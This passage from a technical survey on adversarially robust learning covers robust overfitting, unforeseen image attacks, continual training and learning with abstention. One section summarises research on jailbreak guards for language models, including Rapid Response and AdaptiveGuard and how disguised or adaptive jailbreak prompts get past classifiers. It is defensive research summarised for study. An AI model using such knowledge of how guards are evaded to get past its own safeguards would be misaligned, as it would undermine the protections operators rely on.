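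The first obstacle is that a predictor can withstand A on an example and still mislabel a perturbation of it that A found earlier. Suppose A reaches point 750 when it attacks cut 900 but misses it when it attacks cut 768. The first attack shows that point 750 should be −, but a run of CycleRobust may still return cut 768, which mislabels it. Boosting needs voters that are correct at the points already found, and a perfect oracle guarantees this because every voter is then correct on all of U(x). Training the voters on the found points too would break the compression argument, because a few clean examples would no longer be enough to rebuild the vote.

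The other obstacle is that the list of perturbations may be incomplete. RLUA queries the oracle until the list contains every pattern of right and wrong labels, but A can return nothing while some patterns are still missing. The vote can be wrong on perturbations with those patterns, and A may find the mistake when it attacks the vote. The 2026 bagging proofs have the same difficulty, since they require each voter to make no robust errors on its own part of the sample.

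### Robust on the training images, less so on new ones

Like the longest survivor, adversarial training attacks the current network and learns from the attacks that succeed. However, it reuses the same images, so surviving an attack on one of them no longer tests the network on new data. Montasser and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues, who observed in 2018 that networks trained against PGD often fail to withstand PGD on new images.

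Rice and colleagues measured how this failure develops during training. They trained networks against PGD on four image collections and tracked the robust test error, which is the share of test images on which PGD fooled the network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the error fell to 43.2% soon after the first planned cut in the size of the training steps. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. They call this robust overfitting.

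The best remedy they found was to stop early. Stopping at the best point brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, a newer method whose reported error of 43.4% researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Larger networks did not prevent overfitting, and neither regularization nor data augmentation alone improved much on early stopping. (They chose the best point using the test images themselves, so the lowest errors are slightly optimistic.)

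Early stopping with separate validation images follows the same principle as the longest survivor, because it judges each version of the network by attacks on images not used to train it. An engineer can also estimate err_A for a finished network this way, with a margin of error of about one percentage point for 10,000 fresh images. This test only measures the error against A, whereas Theorem 12 also guarantees that training will find a predictor with a small error.

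Hanneke and Shaeiri treat robust empirical risk minimization as the formal version of adversarial training. The class with 300 images shows that a minimizer can be perfect on its sample but poor elsewhere, so the theory allows for robust overfitting. Nobody has shown that neural networks overfit for the same reason, but Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that ideas from bagging might help.

### Attacks that nobody trained against

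Many defences have failed because their designers tested them against attacks that were too weak. Rice and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many defences relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient uninformative, so attacks that followed it failed even though mislabelled perturbations still existed. Attacks adapted to the defences then defeated them. Cut 768 similarly survived only because the program searched in the wrong places.

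A new attack may also use perturbations that the defender never considered. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one whose perturbation sets strictly contain those used in training. A learner that does not know U cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both it receives inputs that its own attack program never produced.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well training against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes against eight kinds of attack, including small pixel changes, warping, and simulated fog and snow. To score a network against an attack, they summed its accuracy over six strengths of the attack and expressed the total as a percentage of what the best networks trained against that attack achieve.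 A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as if its designers had known the attack.

The table shows the results for networks trained against attacks that limit the change in each pixel.

| Largest change per pixel in training | Score against the same kind of attack | Average score against six other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
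| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against stronger pixel attacks at first improved robustness to both pixel attacks and the other six kinds, but then improved it only for pixel attacks. Someone who tested only pixel attacks would have chosen the third network over the second, even though the third was worse against the other six kinds. Training against attacks that limit the total size of the change did better, averaging 50.7. Training against both kinds together took twice as much computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

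These results are consistent with Theorem 12, which gives no guarantee against attacks not used in training. They also do not contradict the result on combined perfect oracles, which covers only the attacks in the combination.

*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor to the benchmark with eighteen new attacks, again on the grounds that defenders are unlikely to have every future attack available during training.

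### Updating a network as new attacks appear

If training cannot anticipate new attacks, the defender can update the network when they appear. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, using a sequence of four attacks on CIFAR-10. The first limits the total size of the change to the image, the second warps the image, the third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth shifts colours. They trained a network against the first attack for 100 passes through the data, then updated it for ten passes whenever a new attack arrived.

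The table gives the percentage of test images that the network labelled correctly under each attack when every update used only the newest attack. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network labelled it correctly under all four attacks.

| Latest attack in training | Total size | Warping | Per pixel | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
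| Warping | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| Per pixel | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Colour | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

The network learned to withstand warping, then lost nearly all of that ability in two updates. The Standard Optimal Algorithm cannot forget like this, because it never misclassifies the same altered input twice. A network that forgets old attacks has no mistake bound, and an attacker who alternates between two attacks might fool it indefinitely.

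Dai and colleagues tried two remedies. One is to keep using the old attacks in each update. The other is a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's output scores away from those for the clean image, which they justify with a bound. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average losses under two attacks, and let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the largest distances by which the attacks can move the scores for x. Then, with high probability over n random examples,

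L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of ( r₁(x) + r₂(x) ) + D

Here M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound holds because each attack can change the loss on x by at most M times the distance it moves the scores.

The penalty reduces this distance for the attacks used in training. For a future attack, r₂ is unknown and may be large, so the bound does not guarantee robustness to unseen attacks. The bound also uses the true largest distance, which an attack program that can miss may underestimate.

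In the experiments, the penalty did help against unseen attacks. The network trained only on the first attack labelled 48.2% of warped images correctly with the penalty and 2.1% without it. The next table compares the networks after all four attacks. The hours are totals for the initial training and the three updates, except in the last row.

| Training method | Withstood all four attacks (%) | Hours of training |
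|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Random choice among known attacks | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Random choice among known attacks, with penalty | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| Worst known attack for each image | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| Worst known attack for each image, from scratch | 37.4 | 61.1 |

Using old attacks made the largest difference and took no extra time. Adding the penalty to the random choice gained another 5.5 points but took 11 more hours. Updating on the worst known attack for each image, without the penalty, took about the same total time and produced a model that withstood slightly more attacks. This method is also the closest to CycleRobust with a combined oracle. However, its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for the random choice with the penalty, and that delay matters when attackers are already exploiting a weakness.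 On two other image collections, training from scratch did better than updating.

Robustness to unseen attacks is still low in absolute terms. Dai and colleagues also trained networks on a single attack and tested them on twelve kinds of attack. Networks trained without a penalty withstood all twelve on at most 1.3% of images, and the best penalty tested raised this to 8.4%.

Theorem 12 applies only if some predictor in H is correct at every point the attacker shows. With these error rates, none of the networks comes close. For imperfect attackers, Montasser and colleagues left open the agnostic case, which drops this condition.

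### Language-model guards that learn from a few attacks

Developers of language models face the same problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give harmful answers. Many systems include a guard, a separate classifier that reads each prompt and blocks it if it looks unsafe. In the theory's terms, a clean example x is a plainly worded harmful request labeled "unsafe", and U(x) contains all its disguised versions, which nobody can list in full.

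*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and update the guard quickly, instead of trying to build one that withstands every attack. The researchers tested this with six jailbreaking strategies against three language models. For each strategy, the defender saw one successful jailbreak. Another language model then generated roughly 1,000 similar prompts, and the researchers trained the guard on these and on harmless ones.

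The updated guard reduced the success rate of new jailbreaks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies, and by 93.6% when they used variants the defender had not seen. It refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Without the generated prompts, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test. With all of them, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

No theorem in the 2021 paper predicts such a large gain from one example. An online learner may need up to lit(H) corrections, and each may rule out very little. The language model that writes the variants adds outside information about what else is likely to be in U(x), and the learner in the theory has no such information.

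The test was also easier than the one in Theorem 12, because the researchers prepared the test prompts in advance, whereas err_A requires the attacker to attack the updated guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it, and that quick updates may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage. A bound on the total number of successful attacks has the same weakness, because it counts trivial and catastrophic successes equally.

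A later paper, *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), tested how well LlamaGuard, a widely used guard, handles attacks absent from its training. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain language, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they were disguised in three unfamiliar ways. The paper's own guard has a detector that flags unfamiliar prompts and then starts an update. The detector found 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. In tests with successive waves of attacks, this guard needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard. After updating, it also did better than LlamaGuard on familiar prompts, scoring 85% against 80% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

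The theory assumes that the learner finds out the true label after every attack, but here the learner relies on a detector instead. If the detector misses a jailbreak, the learner isn't corrected, and the attacker can use the same prompt again.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that language-model defences with strong results on fixed benchmarks have failed once attackers could adapt to them. Its experiments therefore use an attacker that revises each prompt after reading the model's reply. Theorem 12 covers an attacker that adapts to the current predictor, provided its method of adapting stays the same. If the attacker also learns from one example to the next, only the bound for live attackers applies.

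None of these studies computes the Littlestone dimension of its networks or the bounds that depend on it, but counting the possible networks gives a rough upper limit on the dimension. AdaptiveGuard has 137 million parameters, and if each takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^4,384,000,000 different guards. A mistake tree of depth k needs 2^k predictors, so the Littlestone dimension is at most about 4.4 billion. For ε = δ = 0.05, the longest survivor would have to withstand 504 attacks in a row, which is easy to test. But the limit on the total number of attacks would be about 2.2 trillion, and even that assumes an online learner with the optimal mistake bound, which nobody has shown that gradient-based training of these networks achieves.

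## Does partial knowledge of the perturbations, or permission to abstain, help?

Every learner so far that succeeds when U is unknown relies on attacks, because it starts with no information about the perturbations. Engineers usually have some information. For example, they may be confident that an attacker can change every pixel by a small amount, and unsure only how small. Lechner, Pathak and Urner study this situation in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*. Their learner is given a family G of perturbation types that contains the true U. Each type assigns a set of perturbations to every input. G can be infinite, whereas Ashkezari's mistake bounds for such families require it to be finite.

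### Fitting the largest type the data allow

Some families have a natural order. For a class H, type U₂ is at least as large as type U₁ if, for every input x, every predictor in H that labels some point in U₁(x) differently from x also labels some point in U₂(x) differently from x. This is true if U₁(x) is contained in U₂(x) for every x, but containment isn't necessary. Suppose one type can turn point 500 into 510 or 520, and another can turn it only into 525. For cuts, the second type is larger, because any cut that separates 500 from 510 or 520 also separates it from 525.

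A family is ordered if, for any two members, one is at least as large as the other. Balls of unknown radius form an ordered family for every class. The hidden-cut family is not ordered, because moving the cut from 300 to 700 enlarges the perturbation set of point 1 but shrinks that of point 1,024.

Lechner, Pathak and Urner prove that clean examples alone are enough for robust learning in the realizable setting when the family G of perturbation types is ordered and the class H has finite VC dimension. The learner finds the largest type in G for which some predictor in H makes no robust errors on the sample, and returns that predictor. Because the setting is realizable, some predictor in H also makes no robust errors on the sample under the true type U, so the type the learner finds is at least as large as U. A predictor that is robust to the larger type is also robust to U.

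For example, suppose an attacker can move each of the 1,024 points by up to r positions, where r is unknown. The clean examples are points 1 to 300 with label + and points 701 to 1,024 with label −. Once the sample contains points 300 and 701, the largest possible r is 200, and the learner returns cut 500. If the true r is 50, every cut from 350 to 650 is robust, including cut 500. For halfspaces and Euclidean balls, the same rule gives the support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

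There may be no largest type that passes the test, for instance if every radius below 3 passes but 3 does not. The paper solves this by adding limits of predictors to H, which doesn't raise the VC dimension. If the radius is a k-bit number, binary search finds the largest passing radius with about k calls to RERM.

The 300 images showed that a predictor with no robust errors on the sample can still do badly on new examples. Lechner, Pathak and Urner therefore use their rule inside the 2019 boosting algorithm, which gives a bound of

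O( d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε )

examples. Bagging improves this. The theorem that Montasser proved in 2026 holds for any deterministic RERM, and on realizable data the new rule is an RERM for the true U, even though the learner doesn't know U. Together the two results reduce the bound to O((d + log(1/δ))/ε), the same as for a known U. For d = 10, a factor of 10,240 becomes 10. In the realizable setting, then, not knowing the radius costs at most a constant factor.

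### When no predictor withstands the true type

The rule depends on realizability, and a three-point example in the paper shows that no rule works without this assumption if the learner has only clean examples. Point 1 has label + and probability 1/4, point 3 has label − and probability 3/4, and point 2 never occurs in clean data. Under the smaller of two perturbation types, the attacker can turn point 1 into point 2. Under the larger type, the attacker can also turn point 3 into point 2. H contains two predictors, which differ only on point 2.

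Samples look the same under both types, so the learner has to guess the label of point 2. If it chooses + and the larger type is true, its robust risk is 3/4, instead of 1/4 with −. If it chooses − and the smaller type is true, its robust risk is 1/4, instead of 0 with +. Fitting the largest type leads to + here, because no predictor withstands the larger type, so the learner wrongly rules that type out.

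With a perfect attack oracle, the learner can solve the problem by binary search. For every subsample on which some predictor withstands some type in G, the learner finds the largest such type and a predictor that withstands it. It sorts the subsamples by these types and tests the middle subsample's predictor, calling the oracle once for each example in that subsample. If the oracle certifies every example, the type is at least as large as U. Otherwise, the type is smaller than U, and no predictor in H withstands U on that subsample.

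Because there are at most 2^m subsamples, the learner can find the point in the list where the types become large enough with about m tests of at most m calls each. It then trains on the largest subsample from that point on. With 1,000 examples this takes about a million calls, whereas the 2021 search for the largest realizable subsample has a bound of 2^1000·lit(H). The learner needs O(d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε²) examples, and neither this bound nor the new bound on calls involves the Littlestone dimension. The computation still takes exponential time if the learner lists every subsample.

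### Where the ordering comes from

*Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023) introduced both the ordering and the rule of fitting the largest type. In strategic classification, unlike in robust learning, only moves towards the label + matter.

The learner also gets different feedback, in the form of altered inputs without labels. A university, for example, publishes an admission rule and receives applications that students have adapted to it, but it won't know for years which applicants would have graduated. The applications still show how far applicants can move. If more of them cross the boundary than a candidate type allows, the candidate is too small. For ordered families, the learner can therefore do a binary search over about 1/ε candidates in O(log(1/ε)) rounds, even in the agnostic setting, provided that the sets of inputs from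 which applicants can cross a boundary have finite VC dimension.

Manipulations without such structure can be much harder to learn. In *Strategic Classification Under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao et al. (2023) prove that when manipulations are not balls, the numbers of mistakes and examples may have to grow in proportion to the size of H, even if the learner sees both the original and the altered data.

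### Several ordered families

An engineer may also be unsure whether to measure the size of a change by the number of altered pixels, the sum of the changes, their Euclidean length or the largest single change. Each measure gives an ordered family of balls, and G is the union of the four families.

Clean examples are no longer enough, even for two families and realizable data. One example uses threshold classifiers on the real line, with clean examples at −3 (label +) and 3 (label −). In the first family, the attacker can move points at or below 0 by less than r and points above 0 by less than r/2. In the second, the two limits are swapped. For r = 4, the boundary has to be at 1 for the first family and at −1 for the second. The clean samples are the same in both cases, but a predictor that is right in one case has robust risk 1/2 in the other.

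With an attack oracle, the learner can train one predictor for each of the k families, as if that family contained U. At least one of these predictors is robust. Lechner, Pathak and Urner combine them with Weighted Majority, which adds about log(k)·log(1/ε)/ε² examples. A simpler method is to test each predictor with the oracle on the same O(log(k/δ)/ε) fresh examples and keep the one with the fewest robust errors, which takes k oracle calls per fresh example.

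Even the oracle fails when no finite number of ordered families covers G. The earlier two-radius example, with radius a around −3, radius b around 3 and a + b = 6, is such a case. Raising a lowers b, so no two of these types are comparable.

### Refusing to answer

The two-radius problem becomes easy if the predictor may abstain, which means answering "?" instead of + or −. Lechner, Pathak and Urner count an error on a clean example (x, y) in two cases:

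- the predictor mislabels the clean input x or abstains on it
- the predictor gives some perturbation z in U(x) the wrong label

Abstaining on an altered input costs nothing.

To solve the two-radius problem, the learner first assumes that b is 0 and fits the largest a, which gives a predictor that labels everything below 3 as +. It then assumes that a is 0 and fits the largest b, which gives a predictor that labels everything above −3 as −. The learner uses the shared label where the two predictors agree, which is + up to −3 and − from 3 onwards, and abstains in between. This combined predictor is correct on both clean inputs and never mislabels a perturbation, whatever a and b are, and the learner doesn't need an oracle to build it.

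The same method works for any union of k ordered families in the realizable setting. The learner trains one predictor per family and answers only where all k agree. One of them is robust against the true U, so the unanimous answer can be wrong on a perturbation only where that predictor makes a robust error. If the predictors disagree on a clean input, at least one mislabels it. Each predictor therefore only needs risk at most ε/k, which bagging achieves with about k·(d + log(k/δ))/ε examples. The paper's bound, d·2^d·k²·log(k/δ)/ε, is larger partly because its proof counts disagreements between pairs of predictors.

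### Learning with no information about U

For some classes, a learner that can abstain needs neither a family G nor an oracle. It keeps every predictor in H that labels the whole clean sample correctly, answers where they all agree, and abstains elsewhere.

In the realizable setting, the predictors the learner keeps include the robust predictor h*. Whenever the learner answers, it gives the same label as h*, which is correct on every perturbation, so it never mislabels a perturbed input, whatever the perturbation set U is. Its only possible error is to abstain on a clean input, and the disagreement coefficient measures how often that happens.

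Let B(h*, r) contain the predictors in H that differ from h* on at most a share r of clean inputs, and let DIS(B(h*, r)) be the set of inputs on which at least two of these predictors disagree. The disagreement coefficient is

θ = the supremum, over all r between 0 and 1, of Pr[ x ∈ DIS(B(h*, r)) ] / r

For cuts, θ is at most 2 for every distribution. Cuts that differ from h* on at most a fraction r of clean inputs can lie on either side of h*, so together their disagreements with h* cover at most a fraction 2r of clean inputs.

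With enough examples, every predictor the learner keeps differs from h* on at most a fraction ε/θ of clean inputs, so the learner abstains on at most a fraction ε. Lechner, Pathak and Urner give a bound of O((d + log(1/δ))·θ²/ε²) examples, where θ is the largest value of the coefficient over all distributions. Standard bounds for realizable data reduce θ²/ε² to θ/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

For threshold classifiers on the real line, the learner abstains between the rightmost positive example and the leftmost negative example. With ε = δ = 0.05, 146 clean examples are enough for any distribution and any perturbation set U. Without abstention, no finite number of examples and oracle calls is enough for this class.

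But few classes have this property. Suppose each predictor labels one interval of the real line + and everything else −, and all the clean examples are −. Any unseen input could still lie in a very short + interval that contains none of the examples, so the learner has to abstain on every input it has not seen.

The star number measures how common such situations are. It is the largest number s for which there are s points and a predictor h₀ such that, for each point, H contains a predictor that differs from h₀ on that point and agrees with it on the others. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) relates the worst-case disagreement coefficient to this number. The star number is 2 for cuts and infinite for intervals. It is also infinite for halfspaces in the plane, because a straight line can separate any one of finitely many points on a circle from the rest. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and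 Shetty note in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that it is infinite for most classes of interest.

### Looking at the test inputs first

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a method that works for every class of finite VC dimension, including intervals and halfspaces. The attacker may alter inputs in any way, as long as one predictor in the class labels every input correctly, altered or not. However, the learner has to see the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which of them to answer.

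The learner first trains an ordinary predictor h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows h then replaces any of n clean test inputs with inputs of their choice. The Rejectron algorithm searches for another predictor in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs it has not yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects every test input on which the two disagree and searches again.

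Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the search ends, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the test inputs that the learner answers. Otherwise f itself would have been a valid choice for another round. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few new clean inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs it mislabels and the share of clean inputs it rejects are both at most

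√( (2d/n)·log₂(2n) ) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, with d = 2, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this is 7.6%.

The test inputs matter because an attacker can find one mistake and repeat it, and a predictor fixed in advance gets every copy wrong. When many test inputs fall in a region without training examples, Rejectron rejects that region. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the rate √(d/n) is optimal apart from logarithmic factors, and that the learner needs on the order of d/ε² labelled examples and as many test inputs. They also show that if the best predictor has error rate η on both the training and the test data, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. An error rate of 1% can therefore lead to a combined rate on the order of 10%.

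### Abstaining one input at a time

Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty study a learner that must respond to each of T inputs as it arrives. An attacker can replace any number of clean draws with inputs of its choice. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label, but never finds out whether the input was clean. A wrong answer always counts as an error, while an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

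For cuts, a learner that answers only when all remaining predictors agree makes no mistakes and at most about 2·ln T clean abstentions in T rounds, or about 28 in a million rounds. For intervals, the learner has to risk some mistakes. For example, it can answer − between two known − points, because a mistake there reveals where the + interval is.

Goel and colleagues generalized this idea to all classes of finite VC dimension for a learner that knows the clean distribution D. Their algorithm makes O(d²·log T) mistakes and at most 6d clean abstentions on average. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced d² to d. Let V be the set of predictors that agree with all the labels so far, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible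 way. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V)

where β is a number it chooses. When an input x arrives, it splits V into the predictors that label x with + and those that label it with −. If both parts have more than 3/4 of the uncertainty Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label of the part with more uncertainty.

Each mistake leaves the learner with the other part and so reduces Θ to at most 3/4 of its value. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

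d·ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

Clean abstentions are rare for a different reason. If both parts can label the same k points in every way, V can label those points together with x in every way. A set of k + 1 points has β times the weight of a set of k points, so on average over clean inputs the uncertainties of the two parts add up to at most (1 + 1/β)·Θ(V). The learner abstains only if they add up to more than 1.5·Θ(V), which happens with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, it therefore abstains on an average of at most 2T/β clean inputs. For d = 10, a million rounds and β = T, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on an average of at most two clean inputs.

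The proof also covers the live attacker of Montasser and colleagues, who sees each clean input before altering it. The mistake bound holds for any sequence of inputs, and the chance of abstaining on a fresh clean draw is still at most 2/β. For cuts on the real line, a live attacker can succeed any number of times against a learner that must always answer. If the learner knows D and may abstain, at most 48 attacks succeed in a million rounds.

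Not knowing D makes the problem harder. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that some class of VC dimension 1 forces a total of order √T mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs over T rounds. Each predictor in the class corresponds to a path in a tree and labels the points on that path + and all others −. For a million rounds, the attacker divides the stream into 1,000 blocks. In each block, it shows random children of the next node on a hidden path, and only one of that node's children is labelled +. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are the clean data. The learner can't tell which block that is, so abstaining adds 1/1,000 of an error per round on average. Answering adds about as much, because any new child may be the one labelled +. A learner that knew D would recognize the clean block and could abstain in all the others.

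*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when D is unknown. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner makes at most about T^(3/4) mistakes and d²·T^(3/4) clean abstentions. This guarantee requires the attacker to fix its inputs in advance. For such attackers, Blanchard and colleagues then found the optimal tradeoff. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can make O(T^α) mistakes and O(d·T^(1−α)) clean abstentions, and for some classes no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Balancing the two terms gives an error of order √(dT). If the attacker adapts to the learner, comparable guarantees exist for halfspaces and some other structured classes, but not for every class of finite VC dimension.

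### How much the learner may refuse

The table compares the methods in the realizable setting, leaving out constants and logarithms other than log T.

| Method | What the learner needs | Classes covered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across k ordered families | Clean labelled examples and the families | Finite VC dimension | On perturbations of at most a share ε of examples |
| Agreement of all consistent predictors | Clean labelled examples | Finite disagreement coefficient | None |
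| Rejectron | Clean labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs | Finite VC dimension | A share √(d/n) of test inputs |
| Sequential abstention, known D | D, and the true label after each answer | Finite VC dimension | d·log T in T rounds |
| Sequential abstention, unknown D | The true label after each answer | Finite VC dimension, if the attacker plans in advance | √(dT) in T rounds, if balanced |

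None of these guarantees limits how many altered inputs the learner refuses. On the row of 1,024 points with a hidden cut, a predictor that answers only on points 1 and 1,024 has zero abstention loss for every cut, but it refuses all 1,022 points in between. An attacker who can alter every input could make such a predictor useless without causing any wrong answers. The share of test inputs that Rejectron refuses is at most the share of clean inputs it would have refused plus the share that the attacker altered. If the attacker alters 90% of the inputs, this bound allows it to refuse every altered input.

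How much an abstention matters depends on what happens next. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take so that it can start work early. If it abstains, it waits for the answer, as it would have without guessing. But when a content filter sends doubtful images to human reviewers, every abstention takes up their time, and an attacker can overwhelm them with such images.

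An attack oracle can reduce how often the learner abstains. In the two-radius problem, the boundary can be anywhere between −3 and 3. If the learner submits cut 0 with the clean input −3, the oracle's answer shows which half contains the boundary. Ten such calls, each halving the range, leave a width of at most 6/1,024, or about 0.006. The learner can then limit its abstentions to that range and correctly label every altered input outside it.
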